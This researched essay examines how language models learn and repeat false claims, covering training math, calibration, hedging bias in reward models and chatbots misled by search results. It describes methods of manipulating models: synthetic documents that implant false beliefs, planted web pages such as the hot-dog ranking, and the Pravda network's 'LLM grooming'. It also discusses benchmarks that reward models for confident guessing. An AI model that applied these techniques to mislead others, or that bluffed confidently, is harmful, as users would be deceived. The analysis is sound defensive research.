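Review articles, papers on animal models and grant proposals made the same claim about beta amyloid in different settings. Repeating a claim this way produces the kind of consistent, varied text that implanted beliefs most deeply in these experiments.

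### Documents that call the claim false

A page that corrects a false claim usually has to repeat it. To test whether a warning prevents a model from learning the claim, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in the egregiously false claims, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

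The model could understand the notices, and when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false. During training, however, either it did not use this ability or the ability did not stop the claims from changing its weights. A more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

Only an instruction to pretend prevented the model from learning the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which they told it that the claims were false and instructed it to act as if they were true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training had taught the model to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. Instructions to pretend were only partly effective when they appeared in documents instead of conversations.

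Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried a shorter form of denial by replacing their random tags with "is" and "is not". Direct questions about whom an alias stood for showed that models had learned more from the "is" statements. But "is" statements had no advantage on questions about what followed from the person's identity, such as which country they had lived in.

Models also have trouble with negation in questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that when "not" was added to a question, recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They attribute this to models handling "not" by suppressing the original answer, sometimes too weakly. Learning a denied claim in training is a different problem, but in both cases the model keeps an association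 despite the negation.

Among corrections, the closest parallel to the experiment with notices is a retracted paper that stays online in full under a retraction notice. A model trained on that page gets one sentence of warning and thousands of words that assert the claim. Satire with a disclaimer at the top has the same structure. A crawler may also collect the text without the notice, in which case the model would not see the warning at all.

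A good debunking page is different because it argues against the claim throughout and gives the correct answer. None of these experiments trained models on such pages, so they do not show that debunking backfires. But they suggest that a correction should state the truth directly and repeat the falsehood as little as possible. For example, "hockey players hit a puck" gives a model a fact to learn in place of the error, while "hockey players do not hit a ball" mainly pairs "hockey" with "ball" again. Made-up subjects are harder to correct this way. Bixonimania has no real symptoms to describe, so the best available replacement is a positive statement about its origin, such as "researchers made up bixonimania."

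The number of corrections also matters. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, few answers switched to the false claim when true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one, but about three in ten did when the numbers were equal. A single correction may therefore do little in training against a claim that many pages have copied, but it can do more when a model reads it while answering. When Slocum and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a detailed search result that contradicted the implanted claim, belief in the claim fell much further than it had in response to arguments. A false search result had a similarly strong effect on the original model, which had answered correctly without it.

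## Why does a model sound sure of a claim that few sources support?

Many obscure falsehoods have no published correction. A model can state such a falsehood as confidently as a fact from a standard textbook, even if it appears in only five documents in a corpus of billions. The penalty used in pretraining explains much of this confidence.

### Matching the documents

The example of the two birthplaces, where the best prediction matched a 60–40 split among the documents, is one case of a general formula. Suppose that w documents give a wrong answer to some question and r documents give the right one, in contexts that the model can't tell apart. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of q, its total penalty on these documents is

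−w log q − r log(1 − q)

The slope of this penalty is −w/q + r/(1 − q). The slope is zero, and the penalty is at its lowest, when

q = w / (w + r)

If five documents give a wrong answer and 500 give the right one, the training penalty is lowest when the model assigns the wrong answer a probability q of 5/505, or about 1 percent. Without the 500 right documents, the penalty is −5 log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. Documents on other subjects add nothing to this part of the penalty, so the total size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula.

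Sources that don't mention a claim don't count against it either. People who have never heard of bixonimania don't write pages saying so, and textbooks that leave it out contain no sentence about it for the model to predict. A doctor, by contrast, may doubt that a disease exists because no textbook mentions it.

The formula gives the value that training pushes toward, but a real model may stop well short of it. Five exposures in a huge corpus may change the model only slightly. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions about cause and effect to test models trained on *The Pile*, a public training corpus. The models' accuracy on text from the corpus was within 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy on newer text, and they remained uncertain about both.

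Models have limited capacity and share weights among similar facts. A model whose training data includes five pages about the founder of one village also draws on what it learned about thousands of other villages. This can make a false claim easier to learn if it fits the usual pattern and harder if it doesn't, which is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible falsehoods were easier to implant.

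### Five sources or five copies

Someone weighing evidence would instead update the odds of the claim with each independent source. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and a source is four times as likely to state it if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Five independent sources multiply the odds by 4 five times, which gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent.

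If four of the five sources copied the first, they would have stated the claim whether or not it was true, so their copies leave the odds at 4 to 1. Copying with some checking falls in between. If each copier repeats every true claim but catches half of the false ones, each copy doubles the odds, and the total is 4 × 2⁴, or 64 to 1.

The pretraining penalty is lowest at a probability of 1 in all three cases, and also for a single unopposed document, even though the evidence there supports only 80 percent. A model might still learn something about copying, since people write about plagiarism and press releases, but the training objective doesn't require it to discount copies.

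### Invented errors and the reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove their lower bound on invented errors by comparing the task of writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also produce wrong ones.

The exact bound for arbitrary facts uses the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With at least 99 percent probability,

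error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 percent, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must get at least 18 percent wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent, because the third term grows to nearly 12 percentage points.

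In a controlled test, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the rate of invented facts rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus, halved that rate in some cases. The extra weight would presumably also strengthen the model's belief in any false statement among those examples.

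The proof assumes that every statement in the training data is true, so it covers only errors the model invents. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition of hallucination, output with no basis in the training data, which excludes errors copied from that data.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading applies to both kinds of error. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests encourage it to guess.

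One proposed remedy is for the question to state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model with confidence p can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero only when p is above 75 percent.

Such a penalty would help with copied errors that a model has learned weakly. Suppose a few pages have raised the model's probability for a false claim to 40 percent, with the rest scattered over many other answers. Ordinary grading encourages the model to state the claim, while the three-point penalty encourages it to decline. But if the model gives the false claim 95 percent, answering still has the better expected score. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training is less likely to correct an obscure error, because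 the people who write and grade the training examples would have to recognize it.

### How a calibrated model can be sure of a falsehood

A perfectly calibrated model can still be highly confident in a claim that few sources support. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 obscure claims, each stated by five documents and contradicted by none, and 950 of them are true. A model that assigns a 95 percent probability to each claim is perfectly calibrated on this set, even though it assigns the same probability to the 50 false ones. To do better, it would need some way to distinguish the false claims from the true ones, such as evidence that all five documents behind a claim copied the same press release.

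Pretraining also calibrates a model's probabilities to text, and only indirectly to the truth. If the next document on a subject will almost certainly repeat a false claim, the model predicts that document well by giving the claim a high probability. The model looks well calibrated on trivia questions because most of what people write about such facts is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They ran more than 650 tests, sampling 50 answers to each question, and found that pretrained models with a billion weights or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. According to their theory, a model can be well calibrated without knowing more because calibration requires it to predict how its own answers will be distributed, but not to know which answer is correct.

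Checking whether repeated answers agree catches many errors that a model makes up, but not a copied error that it has learned well. Two random guesses at a birthday will match once in 365 tries on average. If a model gives a copied falsehood a probability of 98 percent, two answers will both state it 96 percent of the time. The software that runs a model can also make it seem more certain than it is by always selecting the most probable token. A model split 60–40 between two one-token answers will then give the same one every time.

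Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested agreement on Apple's small on-device model for app developers. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A program that used 15 visible features of confident answers, such as length and hedging, did barely better.

The model also gave high-confidence answers to 69 percent of questions built on false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. When Pandey and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and withheld those that disagreed, the rate of confidently invented answers in that test fell from 75 to 3 percent. On factual questions, accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 43 to 83 percent, so about one in six was still wrong. The model has to guess about a nonexistent thing that no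 page describes, but once a few pages describe it, as with bixonimania, its answers can start to agree.

Larger models show the same limit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of Kalai and colleagues' work published in *Nature*, tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 difficult factual questions. In a second round, each model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The share of wrong answers is each model's plain accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for errors. The table shows percentages of all questions, and the models declined the rest.

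| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors of the first three models. It removed only a third of Claude's, but Claude had declined about a third of the questions without it. Between 13 and 37 percent of the answers that passed were still wrong. Some of these errors may be copied, while others may be mix-ups or guesses that the model tends to repeat. The experiment can't distinguish between them, so it doesn't show how common copied errors are.

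The check also lowered every model's accuracy, which gives a developer who is judged on accuracy a reason not to use it. Stating the penalty in the question made the models decline more often. But without the check, all four still scored below zero when the stated penalty was three or nine points per error, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Frequency and confidence

If exposure builds confidence regardless of truth, models should be more confident in wrong answers that often appeared alongside the subject in their training data. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They couldn't see the training data, so they estimated exposure by counting the Wikipedia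 documents that mentioned both the subject and the model's answer.

For films and songs, confidence in wrong answers rose with this count, even after Ni and colleagues controlled for how well known the subject and the answer were. In GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. In the five open models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The correlation was close to zero for basketball, where players and cities rarely appeared in the same document. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 7 billion to 32 billion weights didn't weaken the pattern for films and songs.

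The median wrong answer from GPT-3.5 appeared with the film in the question in only two Wikipedia documents, compared with nine for the median right answer. This fits the idea that a few documents can matter. But Wikipedia is a small part of a training corpus, and these counts, like Kang and Choi's, include documents that never state the claim. All six models are also several generations old.

Ni and colleagues then used these counts to adjust the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, because right answers usually appear with the subject in more documents than wrong ones do. The same adjustment would probably raise confidence in a falsehood that many pages had copied.

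A frequent association can also override information in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a misleading cue, error rates were 3.6 percent for a Gemini model, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

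Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to how often associations appear in pretraining data. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence that the errors occur, because they took the misleading cues from a database of word associations instead of counting them in a corpus. Their proof also assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the balance between the two competing answers, so they assume much of what they set out to prove.

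Frequency is unlikely to be the only cause. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) often detected the first token of the right answer inside models that went on to give a wrong one. When they removed the part of the model's final internal state linked to token frequency, some answers changed, but the new answers were rarely right.

### Where stated certainty comes from

The words a model uses to state its confidence have their own sources in the training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the public training data of several open models. For each test question, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating and the model's reply. They then estimated how much each text had influenced the rating by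 comparing how training on the text and on the rating would each change the model's weights.

In a model with 13 billion weights, texts about the subject had more influence than texts about confidence 0.78 times as often as they had less. In a related model with 7 billion weights, the ratio was 1.42. The larger model's ratings therefore seem to depend more on general phrases about being confident than on texts about the subject. Xia and colleagues caution that individual estimates of this kind are noisy. They also searched for texts by shared words, which could miss relevant texts that are worded differently.

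Stated confidence is partly imitation, but it also reflects an assessment the model forms of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence through models' internal activations and found that this assessment forms as the model writes the answer, before it produces a confidence rating. The assessment accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

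Neither study tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects the number of independent sources behind a claim. There is little reason to expect it to, since a model that answers without searching can assess itself only from what it retained from training.

### What happens to "may"

Careful authors often hedge a claim that has little support, and a model that kept the hedge would at least warn its readers. But pretraining treats "may" like any other token, so a model should learn to hedge where its documents do, which makes its hedging depend on their genre. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that small English models trained on web text expressed uncertainty in about 4 percent of answers, whether the subject was familiar or made up. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedges are rare, did so in less than 1 percent of answers and described time machines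 in the same tone as real events.

Post-training tends to discourage hedging. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements that emphasized certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human ratings used to train such reward models also showed a bias against hedges, but no preference for emphasis.

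The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on answers introduced with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the direction in the models' activations that corresponded to hedging. The corrected models preferred hedged answers mainly on questions that they had got wrong.

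The experiments on reward models used hedges about the speaker's own knowledge, such as "I'm not sure." A hedge in a source is part of the claim, since "the protein may cause the disease" is a weaker claim than "the protein causes the disease." Training that discourages the first kind of hedge could weaken both, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

There is clearer evidence that models drop qualifications from text in their prompt. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated the findings too broadly in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when told to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries by models as in summaries by people. This resembles the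 transmutation that Greenberg found in citations, but it happens in a single step and doesn't change the model's weights.

Developers can also train a model to hedge more. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples several answers to the same question, adds stronger hedges the more the answers disagree, and fine-tunes the model on the result. A model trained this way should hedge when it guesses at a birthday, because its guesses vary. The training would not teach it to hedge a copied claim that it repeats every time, because the method doesn't measure how many sources support an answer.

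## Can one wrong web page mislead a chatbot that searches the web?

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a single page, whereas a model usually needs repeated exposure to learn a claim in training. The risk is greatest when no other page covers the subject.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how a chatbot could turn a loose mention of a disease into a diagnosis. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time.

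According to an April 2026 report in Nature, the first blog posts about bixonimania went online on 15 March 2024. On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were already presenting it as real. Two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May.

In a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data. She planned the hoax around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and put the word in several kinds of source to make it seem credible. She also says that chatbots now take in real-time information from the internet.

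The dates suggest that the first answers came from live search. They appeared only 29 days after the blog posts. For the answers to have come from training, developers would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it in that time. Models also needed far more exposures than a few posts to learn invented biographies. Confirming that the answers came from search would take a record of the pages each chatbot retrieved. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some human filter between the blogs and the chatbots and was surprised to find none. Live search would explain this, because nobody reads through search results before a chatbot uses them.

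The chatbots could also have made up a description when someone asked about bixonimania by name, as models often do with things that don't exist. But Osmanovic Thunström sometimes described only the symptoms. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A model is very unlikely to guess an invented name, so it must have picked the name up from text about the disease, through one route or the other.

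The preprints contained obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", the methods section said that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. These signs can't have influenced the answers of 13 April, which came almost two weeks before the first preprint. A peer-reviewed article later cited the work anyway and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that this article made the disease look more real to the chatbots. That is plausible, but the article's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else online by then.

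Chatbots gave mixed answers about bixonimania in 2026. By then the posts and preprints could have entered training data, and after Nature's report a search could also return pages that exposed the hoax. The timing of these answers therefore doesn't indicate whether they came from training data or from search.

### Hot dogs and hula hoops

A test in February 2026 shows much more clearly how a false claim can get from a web page into a chatbot's answers. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking when asked, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can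 ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini repeated the page's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it was more careful or slower to find the page.

The chatbots must have found the page by searching, not in their training data, because no company trains and releases a new model within a day. Gizmodo instead blames companies for feeding unvetted pages into their models.

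Germain repeated the trick with a page about made-up traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer from Scientific American searched for the subject, the AI summary at the top of Google's results named an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly managed traffic while spinning three hoops.

Both subjects are data voids, topics with so few credible pages that a search returns mostly poor ones. Hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and there were no reliable sources about them, so Germain's page had no competition. The first blog posts about bixonimania had none either.

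Companies exploit the same weakness to sell things. Gizmodo describes a brand of cannabis gummies that got an AI tool to call its products "free from side effects". It also describes AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey that came straight from press releases. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

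Once Germain's claim had spread, a second false page failed to replace it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a false claim that she had won a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because several pages now repeated his original claim, including a BBC article that called it untrue. If he is right, a correction helped to keep the chatbot repeating the false claim. But this was a single attempt, and the two pages differed in age and in which websites linked to them, so it is weak evidence that repetition was the reason.

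The answers changed after the story became known. When Gizmodo checked, Google answered that there were no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical list of champions. When pressed for real information, it traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source". A chatbot can identify that several pages have one origin, at least after journalists have written articles saying so.

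### When the bad source is the only source

Germain's page was on an unknown personal site, so a chatbot had little to judge it by. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) made the judgment much easier in *The SMeL Test*. They used a language model to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document had a web address showing its supposed source. They instructed the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources, and mixed the documents with irrelevant web pages to imitate search results.

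Ahdritz and Kleiman set three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document answered the question, and the model was supposed to say "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an untrustworthy one gave different figures, and the model had to choose the reliable figure. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from two documents, and a grader checked whether the summary included a fact found only in the untrustworthy one. The table gives the percentage of failures when the untrustworthy document was fan fiction and the reliable one was from Britannica.

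| Model | Fan fiction alone | Britannica gives another figure | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always copied a number from fan fiction when it had no other source, but rarely did so when Britannica disagreed, so it could evidently tell the two apart. About half of o3's summaries included a fact from the fan fiction that the Britannica article didn't mention, which fits the same pattern because nothing contradicted it. A conflicting source seems to have discouraged o3 from using the fan fiction much more than the words "fanfiction.net" did.

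Gemini 2.5 Pro was more careful, but it also failed to apply its own judgments about sources. While planning one summary, it classified a fan fiction story as creative writing, not a factual source. Only that story mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program". In its draft, Gemini wrote that the agency might give out grants for resilience projects, and in the final summary it named the program.

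Models that reason at length before answering did better overall than models that don't, but larger models in the same family were not clearly better than smaller ones.

Synthetic documents may be easier to tell apart than real ones, so Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites. They inserted a conflicting trivial detail into each pair, such as the color of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29 percent of the time. Gemini failed 24 percent of the time, but this included the roughly 22 percent of questions it answered with "I don't know." It hardly ever chose the unreliable version. When asked to explain one of its "I don't know" answers, Gemini called the Reuters document more trustworthy, though it hadn't used that to choose a color.

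### One false page above several true ones

These results suggest that a good source usually protects a model from a bad one. Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a much less reassuring result in *Synthetic Web*, where models had to search for the good sources themselves.

Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about invented companies, laws and events. Only some of the sites were reliable. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. The models could search as often as they liked, within a generous limit, and open any of the ten results from each search.

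The experiment compared ordinary search results with results that had one false article at the top of the first search. Everything else stayed the same, so the true articles remained available. Every model answered each question ten times under both conditions.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 percent | 18.2 percent |
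| o3 | 48.4 percent | 16.7 percent |
| o1 | 39.0 percent | 8.4 percent |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 percent | 3.8 percent |

One question was about the maximum penalty for using an unlicensed AI agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles on different sites gave the right answer, $2.5 million. The false article gave the figure as $8.7 million and cited a study that didn't exist. To account for the conflicting figure, it claimed that $2.5 million came from an earlier draft of the law and that people often misreported it. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

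The models searched barely more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool uses per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user would have had no warning. More searching didn't always help. In one case GPT-5 used its tools 162 times to put a series of regulations in order and still got the order wrong.

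The benchmark directly tests whether a model gives weight to the number of sources behind a claim. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often a claim appears, but here the models often gave the false answer even though only one article supported it and several supported the truth. They did this despite a prompt that told them to be skeptical and to compare sources.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat the top result as the best evidence. They didn't move the false article further down the list to test this, so the damage could also come from how persuasive the article was. A page that claims to correct a common mistake gives the reader a reason to dismiss every page that disagrees with it.

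People did far better than the models in a small check with 50 questions from one of the four imitation internets. They answered 98 percent correctly with ordinary results and 93 percent with the false article. But they answered each question under both conditions, so they had often seen it before, and their instructions warned more strongly than the models' instructions did that an article might be plausible but false. Shah and Ozgur reasonably use this result only to show that the answers could be found.

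Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost every question wrong even without the false article. Yet o4-mini was among the best models in the SMeL Test at choosing between conflicting sources, so the benchmark probably also measures how well a model can search and combine what it finds. This affects how to interpret any one model's accuracy, but not the large drop between the conditions with and without the false article, since both used the same questions.

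The contrast between the two studies is sharpest for o3, which was tested in both. It usually chose correctly between Britannica and fan fiction, but its accuracy fell by almost two thirds when a false article topped the search results. The SMeL Test gave the model both documents, one of them from a famous reference work, whereas in the imitation internets every site was unfamiliar and the model had to choose to keep reading. Real searches fall between these two cases. A question about vaccines will bring up well-known health agencies, while a question about a local company or a new law may bring up ten sites that the model has no reason to trust or distrust.

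All six models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment came from OpenAI, and the newest was GPT-5, released in August 2025. The drop may be larger or smaller in the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Which sources do chatbots cite?

Experiments with planted pages can't show how often bad pages turn up in ordinary use. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checking organizations had already examined. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers worded the prompt for each claim in six ways, half as if from someone checking the claim and half as if from someone who already believed it. They then looked up the cited websites in a database of about 8,000 credibility ratings, supplemented with other lists.

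Very few of the rated sources had low credibility: 0.7 percent for Perplexity, 1.1 percent for Qwen Chat, 2.0 percent for GPT-5 and 2.3 percent for GPT-4o. The highest share on any one topic was 4.6 percent, for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine. Prompts from a believer brought up slightly more low-credibility sources than prompts from a fact-checker, mostly in the two OpenAI models, but the differences were within the margins of error.

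The share of conversations that cited a disinformation site was much higher, because each answer cited many pages. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15 percent of its conversations included at least one such site. Perplexity cited about six sources per conversation, and 3.5 percent of its conversations did.

Vykopal and colleagues also split the answers into separate factual statements and checked which sources supported each one, since an assistant can cite a bad page without relying on it. Non-credible sources supported between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the statements, depending on the assistant. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sources, but when it did, they supported about 60 percent of the statements in the answer. An assistant with a low average can therefore still give some answers that rely mostly on non-credible sources.

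GPT-5 switched to a longer reasoning mode on its own in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 0.4 percent of its rated sources had low credibility, compared with 2.2 percent in the rest. This fits the better results of reasoning models in the SMeL Test. But because the switch was automatic, the questions in those conversations may also have differed from the rest.

The audit probably gives a better picture of well-covered subjects than of data voids. Fact-checkers had written about all 100 claims, and almost nine in ten conversations with the OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site. The score also leaves out unrated websites. A personal site like Germain's would probably have had no rating, so an assistant could have relied on it entirely without affecting the score.

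### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about bad pages in search results concerns about 150 websites that researchers call the Pravda network. The sites publish in dozens of languages and look like separate news outlets, but they mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the network was really aimed at AI systems, a tactic called "LLM grooming".

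In March 2025, NewsGuard reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots did so 5 percent of the time and attributed this to gaps in credible coverage rather than manipulation.

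| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6 percent | 5 percent |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4 percent | 8 percent |

The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network's pages than on how often they made false claims. Two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots don't cite sources, and excluding them raises its link rate to about 16 percent, twice the rate in the other study. The rates for false claims differ almost sevenfold. The studies therefore disagree mostly about what the chatbots wrote, rather than whether they found the network's pages.

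The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. One question, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", assumes that the Ukrainian president blocked Donald Trump's social network. He didn't, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no with an explanation and sources. NewsGuard's 33.6 percent is an average over all three approaches, so it doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user who asks a neutral question.

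Neutral wording didn't always prevent the problem, though. NewsGuard also asked, "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" The question refers to a staged video, but four of the ten chatbots presented the event as real, citing articles from the network.

Differences in scoring explain another part of the gap between the two studies. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim as fact or "only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An answer that reported the claim but added that it was unconfirmed would therefore count against a chatbot only in NewsGuard's study. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. That is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counts an answer as a debunk if it classifies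 the claim as misinformation.

The chatbots may also have changed between the two tests. Alyukov and colleagues collected their answers on 22 April, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard had published its results, and five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. NewsGuard's own figures also fell, from 52 percent in March to 24 percent in *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). These figures show how often chatbots failed to counter the network's claims, either by repeating them or by not giving a proper answer. The claims may have differed between the two audits, so the comparison is rough.

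### Data void or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which questions produced links to the network. Three of their questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to the network. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions. The rate was highest, at 20 of 160 answers, for five questions that closely followed obscure stories on the network's own sites, for example about biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had broadly influenced the chatbots, its links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

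Only four of the 34 answers with such links used one to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented the network's articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which is misleading when one report is false and the other corrects it.

This is good evidence that links to the network depend on data voids, but weaker evidence about why chatbots support false claims. Copilot produced nearly all of the links, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so something other than visible links to the Pravda network must explain most of those 21 answers. Gemini may have used other pages or guessed, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out invented answers.

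Sadeghi (2025), who works for NewsGuard and co-wrote its March report, says in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots handle well-documented events reliably and fail in data voids, where credible coverage is thin. For example, nearly all the leading chatbots correctly described the massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity. But several of them repeated a story about Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who had supposedly died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before Russian media invented the pilot, the name had been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant.

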